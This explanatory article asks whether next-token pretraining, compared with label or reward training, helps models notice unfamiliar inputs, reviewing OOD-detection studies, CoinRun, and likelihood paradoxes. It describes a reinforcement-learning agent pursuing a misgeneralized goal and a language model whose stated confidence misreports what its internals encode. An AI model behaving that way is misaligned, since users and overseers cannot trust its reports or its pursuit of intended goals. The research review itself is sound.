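# Does the pretraining objective determine whether a model can notice unfamiliar situations?

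## What it means for a model to notice an unfamiliar situation

A neural network uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Training adjusts the parameters to raise or lower some measured quantity. The pretraining objective is the quantity used in the first stage of training, which usually takes most of the computing. For a language model, it is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text. Other networks start with labelled examples or a reward for acting well.

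People use trained networks on inputs that come from a different source or range of cases than the training data. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the right answer stays the same, as when the input is a cartoon of a cat instead of a photograph. In semantic shift, the right answer is not among those the network can give, as when a network that sorts cats from dogs is shown an aeroplane.

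Such inputs can cause harm. Plaut's UC Berkeley research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut also imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If a vase is in the way, the training data doesn't show whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. Plaut would have the robot ask for help, which requires it to recognise that its training data doesn't cover the situation.

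A model's ability to notice unfamiliar situations may depend on its pretraining objective. A network trained to predict every word of its data might hold more information about what those data are like than a network trained only to label the animal in a picture. Judging that idea requires knowing what each objective rewards and what would count as "noticing".

### Three objectives

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the next-token log loss is

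L(text) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/4 costs about 1.39, and a probability of 1/1000 costs about 6.9. Every token takes its turn as the target. Training therefore rewards whatever helps to predict any part of the text, from spelling to the dates of battles.

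Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is log 4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

A classifier has a different target. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, give the standard loss for C classes as

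L(label) = − Σ_c y_c log p_c

Here y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so only the log of the probability assigned to the right label remains. The next-token loss uses the same logarithm, but here the image itself is never a target. A network trained to sort cats from dogs lowers its loss by encoding the sofa, or whether the thing on the sofa is an animal at all, only if that helps it tell the two labels apart.

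In reinforcement learning the network acts, and training raises the expected reward:

J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards after each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The reward measures how well things went but doesn't show which action would have been best. It also doesn't score the network's probabilities, so an action gets the same reward whether the network chose it with probability 0.51 or 0.99.

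### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Most people never use one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the post-training that turns a base model into a product. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on example answers, with the same next-token loss. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, usually with direct preference optimisation (DPO). A related method uses human preferences to set the reward for reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, the check can set the reward instead, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

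Reinforcement learning can be applied to a language model with little adjustment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model's distribution over tokens. The probabilities that predicted text during pretraining now determine how likely the model is to choose each token, and training scores them by a different rule.

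In current practice, the training stages overlap. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six openly released models from start to finish. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen data, including records of AI agents at work. The team then trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged them, and finished with SFT. One specialist was trained for instruction following and abstention (declining to answer). The released pretraining data already include SFT-style instruction-following examples. If such a model declines to answer a question about something absent from its training data, the next-token objective is only one possible cause.

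### Four things called noticing

People who ask whether a model notices something unfamiliar may have any of four things in mind.

- **Strange input.** The text or image is unlike the training data.
- **Uncertain answer.** Several answers remain plausible. The cause may be chance, which no learning removes (aleatoric uncertainty), or missing knowledge, which more learning could remove (epistemic uncertainty).
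- **Missing knowledge.** The model has not learned the fact that the question requires, whatever probabilities it puts on the possible answers.
- **Disturbed internal state.** Someone has altered the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, and nothing in the input shows it.

An input can be familiar even when its answer is uncertain. The next toss of a fair coin is an example, since the outcome is uncertain although no knowledge is missing. Strange inputs can also have easy answers, as with the question "wHaT;; iS tWo + tWo", which is typed in alternating capitals with stray punctuation.

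An unfamiliar situation is harder to notice when the input looks normal but the model lacks the knowledge to answer, as when someone asks what year the Polish athlete Roman Lewandowicz was born. The name is ordinary, but no such athlete exists. The model may not even be uncertain, since it can put a high probability on one made-up year. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests Polish language models on invented names of this kind, along with the names of famous and obscure real people, to distinguish people who don't exist from those the model hasn't learned about. *PhantomBench* (2026) invents terms and titles by recombining pieces of real ones, then discards any that occur in a web-scale body of text.

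A detector of strange input would flag the scrambled sum but not the question about Lewandowicz, which is the reverse of what a user needs. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a small model trained from scratch only on Classical Chinese. The model's perplexity averaged 229 on ordinary classical prompts and 28,129 on English. It averaged only 74.7 on prompts about invented historical events, because these used stock names and phrasing. Matched prompts about real events averaged lower still, at 31.3, so the missing knowledge did affect perplexity. But the two groups overlapped, and a threshold set to catch English would miss nearly all the invented events.

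For a system that acts, there is a further difference between what looks new and what the system cannot handle. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that has learned to stack cubes, one of which is then replaced with a larger cube or a sphere. The robot can probably stack the larger cube but can't handle the sphere, yet a detector that works from the camera image would flag both. Treating everything new as dangerous is cautious, but it causes false alarms.

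A model can also miss a change that matters because the situation looks familiar. Plaut describes CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Hardly anything in the picture was new. Plaut's group tried using standard OOD detectors to decide when to ask for help, and the more sophisticated ones did no better than asking at random. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and the reward. Some of these changes may not be visible to the agent. If a table becomes slippery, for example, the camera image may stay exactly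 the same.

### From an internal difference to a warning

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce different activity inside a network, a useful warning requires four more things: the network has to represent the difference, an outsider has to be able to measure it, the model has to be able to use it, and the model has to report it or act on it. Evidence for one of these is often presented as evidence for all four.

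Researchers usually measure noticing by turning an internal signal into a score and checking how well it separates two kinds of cases, such as unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The standard summary is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case (here, an unfamiliar input) scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two unfamiliar inputs score 5 and 3 and three familiar ones score 4, 2 and 1, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

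A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives ten answers with 70% confidence and seven are right, it is calibrated on those ten; if five are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for making that distinction, which is no better than chance.

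A score can also measure the wrong sense of noticing. Li and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures of the kind they were trained on, but containing several objects, so that more than one label was correct. The classifiers were rightly uncertain about these pictures, so uncertainty distinguished them from truly out-of-distribution pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A model does not necessarily use a signal that an outsider can read from it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criterion that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. One way to test this is to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using Gemma 3 27B,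 an open Google model that has been through post-training. They gave it multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and computed the average difference in activations between questions it was confident about and questions it was not. Adding that difference to the activations made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This is good evidence that the model uses a signal of how uncertain it is about an answer. The intervention also disturbs the model's internal state, but the experiment did not test whether the model can detect that disturbance.

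A model can report its uncertainty badly even when its activations encode it well. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), simple probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) recovered well-calibrated confidence in forecasts, but the probabilities the model stated in words were distorted. The mismatch was larger in the Classical Chinese model, which used phrases such as "I do not know" in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training texts, in which ministers profess ignorance out of politeness before answering at length. The reversal rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and they treat it as only suggestive. The evidence is clearer that the phrases never became more common on unfamiliar questions as training went on.

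### The argument for "yes", and its rival

The case that next-token pretraining gives a model the ability to notice unfamiliar situations can be set out in four premises.

1. Predicting all of the data forces a network to represent things that a label or a reward lets it ignore.
2. The log loss makes the network's probabilities honest, in the sense that they match how often things happen. (It is a proper loss: its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones.)
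3. Honest probabilities reveal unfamiliar cases.
4. The model can read this signal and say so.

The first premise is initially plausible. Li and colleagues point out that a cat–dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats, because its training didn't require it to learn anything else. But the argument needs all four premises, and they concern different things. According to the third, uncertainty about what comes next indicates that the case is strange or that knowledge is absent, and the examples of the coin and the invented athlete already cast doubt on that inference. The fourth covers both use and report.

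On the rival view, the objective matters less than the breadth of the data, the size of the model and later training. The best precedent for it is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions and kept its accuracy unusually well on shifted images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this gain mainly to the choice of training images, after testing and ruling out the captions and the loss, which many had credited. Similarly, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) found that image-only training caught up with CLIP on questions about pictures once both used the same data. These results are about accuracy, and a model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs without noticing that they are unfamiliar.

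Li and colleagues compared how well 54 image models detect unfamiliar images and found that, among the most accurate ones, the pretraining data made a larger difference. This is partly because some of the best detectors had been pretrained on the supposedly unfamiliar kinds of image.

Few experiments can decide between the two views, because the objective seldom changes alone. A label loss needs labels, which most web text lacks, and a reward needs a task, so a new objective tends to bring new data with it. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, write that earlier comparisons of text models also mixed sizes, architectures, data and training recipes. They built pairs of models on identical data, one predicting the next token and the other filling in hidden tokens. The pairs still differ in a second way, because the model that fills in hidden tokens can use the text on both sides.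 They tested the models on classification, retrieval and text generation, but not on unfamiliar input.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) says that the effects of architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images have not been systematically documented. Genç and colleagues did compare four losses using the same network and data, and networks trained with the ordinary classification loss detected OOD images most consistently. However, all four losses use labels, and they scored some networks differently because a network trained to arrange images by distance doesn't produce class probabilities.

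Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, come closer to testing the effect of the pretraining objective. They trained one network design on the same time-series data with seven label-free methods, including predicting the next stretch of the series, and then tested how well the resulting models detected anomalies. Pretraining usually helped, but no method won consistently, and the ranking changed with the dataset and the performance measure. On one of the five datasets, all seven did worse than an untrained network on two of the three measures.

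## What labels, rewards and text prediction each make a network represent

According to the first premise, predicting all of the data forces a network to represent things that a label or a reward lets it ignore. This matters for noticing unfamiliar situations because a network can't flag a difference that its activations don't contain. The features h(x) of an input x are the activations in the last layer before the output, and a warning score built on them is some function s(h(x)). If a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one produce the same h, no choice of s can give them different scores.

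An objective shapes a network's features only by rewarding information that helps meet it, so training doesn't necessarily remove information that doesn't help. For example, a network that uses ears and fur to tell cats from dogs may detect neither in a picture of an aeroplane, and its features may reflect their absence. The objective therefore gives a reason to expect gaps in what the network represents, but measuring those gaps requires experiments.

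### Labels

Li and colleagues argue that a cat–dog classifier may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, because training never rewarded it for learning what distinguishes an aeroplane from both animals. The classifier's uncertainty estimate can't correct the mistake, because it is based on the same features as its prediction.

They tested this on a small network, ResNet-18, which they trained to sort photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training had required it to tell a cat from any other furry animal, and the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. To score each picture they used the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an input lies from the training data:

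d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how widely the training features spread in each direction. A difference therefore counts for more in directions where the training features vary little. This distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A result from only three classes is easy to criticize, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with a thousand categories. For each network they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested on new images of both kinds. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets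 of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Li and colleagues call 1 minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error, and claim that no method based on the features can remove it. That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images. Still, an ordinary detector is unlikely to separate images that a classifier trained on both kinds could not.

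Much of the error came instead from the distance score. The features often distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but only in a few directions, and the score also counted many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one set of images made detection worse on others.

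Adding an "anything else" category to the label objective can teach a network to recognise things like that category's training examples without teaching it to recognise unfamiliar things in general. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" category but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

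Larger models and more data improved detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes and training methods on images that resemble ImageNet but fall outside its categories. The largest, a version of DINOv2, had learned from internet-scale image data without labels, and it still had an irreducible error of more than 5%. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every size. Li and colleagues still recommend extensive pretraining on many classes, which generally improved detection. The DINOv2 result counts against a simple reading of the first premise, since some error remained after removing the labels and using much broader data.

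A network trained on labels may also register a change that the labels don't describe, provided that the change affects features the network uses to predict them. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, averaged the activations of two ImageNet classifiers over reference images of one kind, then measured how far the activations for new images differed from that average. Photographs of Turkish roads differed clearly from an average made from Indian roads, but sleeping and standing cats differed by almost the same range of amounts from an average made from sleeping cats. Ponde and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need to separate cats by pose to predict ImageNet labels. The labels don't identify a road's country either, but vegetation, vehicles and road markings probably affect features that the network needs for other categories. The cat result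 is weaker evidence that the networks lack pose information, because a comparison of overall activation patterns could miss a pose signal confined to a few units.

### Rewards

A reward is less informative than a label because it is a single number that may arrive only at the end of a long series of actions. The best evidence about what a reward leaves out comes from CoinRun, the video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent trained this way can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) call this failure goal misgeneralization. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an agent could recognise that something had changed and ask for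 help before it went wrong.

They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. Because running right always led to the coin, the agent could earn all 10 points without locating it. To stand in for a human expert, they trained a second agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere. Then they ran the first agent on 1,000 test levels with the coin moved, and let it hand over individual moves to the expert. An agent that hands over every move will play as well as the expert, so they compared methods at equal rates of handing over.

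The first methods used the agent's uncertainty about what to do, measured in five ways: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the agent chose, the raw scores (logits) behind those two probabilities, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the actions. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. All five measures did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, after it had already made the mistake.

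So Trinh and colleagues looked for strange observations instead of uncertain actions. They used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what the training observations have in common and scores new ones by how much they differ from that. One version used the raw screen image and did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. Another used the agent's own features and did clearly better, but its requests for help had no apparent connection with the coin.

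An agent that asked the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was happening in the game, collected the coin significantly more often than one using any of the five uncertainty measures, and about as often as one using the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues think this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

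Two helper policies were trained to test whether better timing of expert help was possible. At each step, they decided whether to use the agent's move or the expert's. They trained on the test levels themselves, so their results show what is achievable, but they are not a practical method. One received the screen image and the other only the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, but they switched to the expert at very different times.

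| What the helper received | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's own features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The helper with the screen image asked only when there was a coin, while the helper with the agent's features asked near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Asking near ledges worked because the coin was often on a ledge in the test levels. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, which would explain why every detector built on them failed.

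This is good evidence, though indirect. Training rewarded the helper for getting coins, not for detecting them, and once it had learned to ask near ledges, a faint coin signal may have added little to its reward. The features also came from the layer just before the output, so information about the coin might have been present in an earlier layer and then discarded. Training a probe on each layer to detect whether a coin is on the screen would be a more direct test.

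A 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarises, changed the rules so that the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. The two best methods were asking when the highest action probability falls below a threshold and asking at random with a fixed probability at each step. An ensemble, which compares several networks, and the SVDD detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. The rule change may explain why the probability threshold did so much better than in 2024, since a request made at the right-hand wall is no longer too late if the expert can take over and go back for the coin. Plaut points out that the step-by-step random rule works for a similar reason. The longer an agent plays without success, the more likely it is to have asked, and running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A late request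 would be of little use if the wrong goal were dangerous.

The reward alone does not explain this failure, because the expert in the 2024 study had the same algorithm and reward as the agent that missed the coin. The expert trained on levels where the coin moved around, so it had to locate the coin to get the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general method, in which an adversary keeps choosing training levels with high regret, meaning levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This made agents less likely to learn the wrong goal, since the adversary has an incentive to find levels where pursuing that goal scores poorly. In both studies the reward stayed the same, and a change in the training levels made it depend on something the agent could previously ignore.

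Training a network to predict the next frame of the original CoinRun levels would put some pressure on it to represent the coin, because the coin is part of the image it has to predict. The network might still fail to represent the coin, because an error over a few yellow pixels adds little to a loss that covers the whole screen. Neither CoinRun study trained such a network.

Developers can also directly reward a model for noticing that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives AI agents database and software tasks with gaps in the instructions that only a person can fill. Its reward depends on how many of an agent's questions were worth asking and how many of the necessary questions it asked. Training on this reward improved both measures on new tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks. The models had presumably learned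 a lot from text beforehand, so the reward may have taught them to use information they already represented. Still, the result shows that reward training doesn't always make a system worse at recognising what it lacks, and that the effect depends on whether the training rewards that recognition.

### Prediction without labels

The fairest test of the first premise would add a prediction task to a network and change nothing else. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, came close to this with images. In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data themselves. They turned each training picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle, alongside its usual task:

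L = L(label) + λ L(rotation)

The constant λ sets the weight of the rotation task, and was 0.5 in the main experiments. A classifier might recognise a zebra by its stripes alone, but stripes don't show whether the zebra is upside down, so the network has to learn something about shape to predict how far an image has been rotated.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding the rotation task hardly changed accuracy on ordinary pictures, but raised average accuracy on pictures corrupted by noise, blur, weather and similar effects from 72.3% to 76.9%. Self-supervision also beat fully supervised methods at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones. Neither improvement required a larger network or more data. This is the clearest support for the premise, since the added objective made the network learn something it could ignore when trained only on labels. However, this is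 a 2019 result on image classifiers, and predicting a picture's rotation is very different from predicting text.

For text, the equivalent comparison is between a model before and after training on labels. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa, a model pretrained to predict hidden tokens in a text rather than the next token. They treated one set of texts, such as messages from online newsgroups, as familiar. They then measured how far other texts lay from that set in the model's feature space, before and after fine-tuning the model to sort the familiar texts into categories.

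The pretrained model separated the newsgroup messages from seven other collections almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.988 and 1. Fine-tuning made detection worse. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the newsgroup messages, the best fine-tuned model also accepted 24.8% of the texts from RTE, a collection of sentence pairs, while the pretrained model accepted none. Detection declined during fine-tuning even as the model got better at sorting the familiar texts. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the features. The pretrained model puts texts of one kind in a single cluster, well apart from other kinds. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per category, and unfamiliar texts end up in the spaces between them.

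The result reversed when the unfamiliar texts came from the same source as the familiar ones. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news items by category and treated some categories as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.

| Distance measure | Pretrained only (AUROC) | After fine-tuning on labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 0.925 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.877 |

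Here the labels helped because they made the model emphasise topic differences that pretraining had not emphasised. The pretrained features may already have contained this information, obscured by unrelated information, as with the irrelevant directions that Li and colleagues found in image classifiers. Either way, training on labels can make a distinction clearer as well as obscure it. An unfamiliar topic in a familiar style is also closer to users' concerns than a switch from newsgroup messages to sentence pairs.

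The experiment is also limited because "familiar" means similar to a set of texts that the researchers have to supply, not similar to RoBERTa's pretraining data. RoBERTa had probably seen plenty of text like the "unfamiliar" collections during pretraining. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the model's features distinguish kinds of text very well, but not that the model can detect when a text is unlike anything it learned from.

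Text pretraining doesn't bring out every distinction that matters to people, either. Ponde and colleagues divided the average distance between groups of sentences by the average distance within them, using GPT-OSS-20B, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Sentences about computer science and from Shakespeare gave ratios of 1.41 and 1.49 in the two models. Hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election gave 1.01 in both. A trained probe might still find the difference, but a detector that relies on distance would not.

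Later work on language models has found that pretraining helps, but only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues tested BART, another text-pretrained model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They flagged an example as unfamiliar when the model was too uncertain about its answer, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples. More than nine in ten examples from two other datasets were also accepted. One of those datasets has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence there may be justified. But pretraining on text did not make the classifier's uncertainty a good way to detect new material.

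A project from MATS, a research fellowship programme, used such signals to supplement guard models, which screen a language model's traffic for harmful content. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the share of harmful cases caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than the project got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The detectors evidently caught some cases that the guard models had missed, though more than half still got through.

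### Agents that also predict

The sharp contrast between reward and prediction also weakens once an agent does both. Some agents learn a world model, a network f that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state s and the action a. The prediction error

e_t = ‖ f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1} ‖

tends to be large in situations that the model hasn't learned. Some training methods add this error to the reward as a bonus, so that the agent seeks out unfamiliar places. Others use it as an alarm after training. In both cases something in the system has a reason to track parts of the world that the task reward ignores.

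Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested the alarm on a simulated robot arm. They trained the arm by reinforcement learning to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 trials. Then they froze the policy and changed the task in five ways: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a box that moved by itself. With the large box, the arm succeeded in only 14 of 100 trials, and there was a dangerous drop in 52, meaning the box fell to the floor or more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

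Three detectors scored almost the same when the task was only to tell whether a step came from a changed environment. One predicted the next state from the current state and action, one predicted several steps ahead, and one made no predictions and measured the distance to the nearest state in a set of recorded training runs. Their average AUROCs were 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. So novelty was detectable in a system whose policy had learned only from reward, and detecting it didn't require a prediction task. This is probably because the designers had already chosen what to represent, giving the detectors 25 numbers that described the arm, the box and the target. In CoinRun, a detector has to find the coin in the pixels or in features that may not include it.

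Prediction did help with a change that no single observation reveals, a heavy box that looks like a light one until the arm tries to lift it. For each dangerous drop, Haider and colleagues worked out the last moment at which stopping the arm would have prevented it. With the heavy box, the detector that predicted the next state raised the alarm in time in 43% of cases, against 10% for the nearest-state detector. When the box started near the edge of the table, the nearest-state detector was in time more often, in 92% of cases against 75%. Averaged over all five changes, the next-state detector was in time for 65% of the drops, and its false-positive rate was 81%. The alarm is therefore much less useful as a safety device than an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting a changed environment suggests.

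In this experiment the predictor was also separate from the policy, so the arm had no access to the alarm and kept acting as before. An agent that plans with its own world model might be able to use the prediction error, but that depends on how its designers connect the error to its planning.

Very large changes can be detectable even without a world model. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests whether a detector for an agent trained on the video game Breakout can pick out frames from other games. At its best setting, an outlier-resistant version of the Mahalanobis distance was right 74% to 89% of the time for frames from Asterix and about 92% for Space Invaders. The ordinary version stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so whether a system seems to register novelty can depend heavily on the measure used.

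### How much of the first premise survives

Training on labels or rewards can leave a network with blind spots. The three-class network that confused dogs with cats and the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin both apparently failed to represent something because ignoring it did not hurt their performance in training. Adding a prediction task can fill in some of what is missing, as it did in the rotation experiment without any new data.

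But the training data also affects what a network represents. With the same reward, the CoinRun expert learned to find the coin once the coin's position varied during training. Pretrained language models have also seen far more varied data than most classifiers or game-playing agents. Uppaal and colleagues chose RoBERTa because earlier work, including a 2020 study by Hendrycks and others, had found that its diverse training data made it better at detecting unfamiliar text. None of these experiments compares what a next-token predictor, a classifier and a reward-trained agent represent after training on the same broad data, so they can't show how much of a language model's advantage comes from predicting tokens.

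The premise holds best in a weaker form: predicting everything pushes a network to represent more of its data than a narrow label or reward does, so an important difference is less likely to be missing altogether. It may still be missing, though, and even when it is present, other information may obscure it. With the news items, for example, predicting text left the unfamiliar categories almost indistinguishable by Mahalanobis distance, and training on labels made them stand out.

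## Why low probability is not the same as unfamiliarity

Even if a network represents what is odd about an input, it still needs a way to turn that information into a warning. A model trained to predict its data seems to have one built in. It assigns a probability to every possible input, and training raises the probability of the training data, so an input with a very low probability should be unlike those data. Researchers have proposed using low probability as a warning since at least 1994. This method needs no labels, and it seems to avoid the weakness that Li and colleagues found in classifiers, whose features may omit whatever makes an input unfamiliar.

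In its simplest form, the third premise is that honest probabilities reveal unfamiliar cases. This is wrong, and the errors are often the opposite of what one would expect.

### The house-number result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on image models. They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for any image, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. An input's likelihood is the probability or density that a model assigns to it. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

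The model averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model assigned the average house number a log-probability about 3,300 bits higher than the average photograph.

The same thing happened with other data and other models. Glow trained on pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST) than to clothes, and stopping the training early didn't prevent this. The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts each token. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

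### Why simple inputs score high

House numbers are simpler images than photographs of animals and vehicles, which may explain the one-way pattern. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* by giving a CIFAR-10 model many kinds of image. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihoods and random noise the lowest. When they averaged the pixels of noise images within larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour, the likelihood rose steadily, although none of these images resembled a CIFAR-10 photograph.

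Serrà and colleagues also measured each image's size after lossless compression, the kind used in PNG files. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. A file compressor not trained on CIFAR-10 would therefore rank the images in almost the same order as the trained models.

A biased coin shows that this can happen even when a model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The probability of 100 heads in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any one sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has probability 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 in 10¹⁵. The run of heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable, yet it would look strange to anyone who knew the coin. Only one sequence is all heads, but about 17 trillion have exactly 90 heads, and their combined probability is 13%.

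In information theory, a source's typical set contains the sequences whose average surprise is close to the source's entropy, which is the average surprise expected from it. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss. Every sequence of 100 tosses with 90 heads averages exactly that, while 100 heads in a row averages only 0.152 bits. A long sequence of tosses will almost certainly be in the typical set, even though the single most probable sequence, all heads, is outside it.

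Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that something similar happens with images. If a model generates images by adding independent Gaussian noise to each of the d pixel values of a plain grey image, plain grey has the highest density. But the samples lie about σ√d from it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so they almost never look plain grey. In their earlier experiments, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they gave a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, but the model never generated one.

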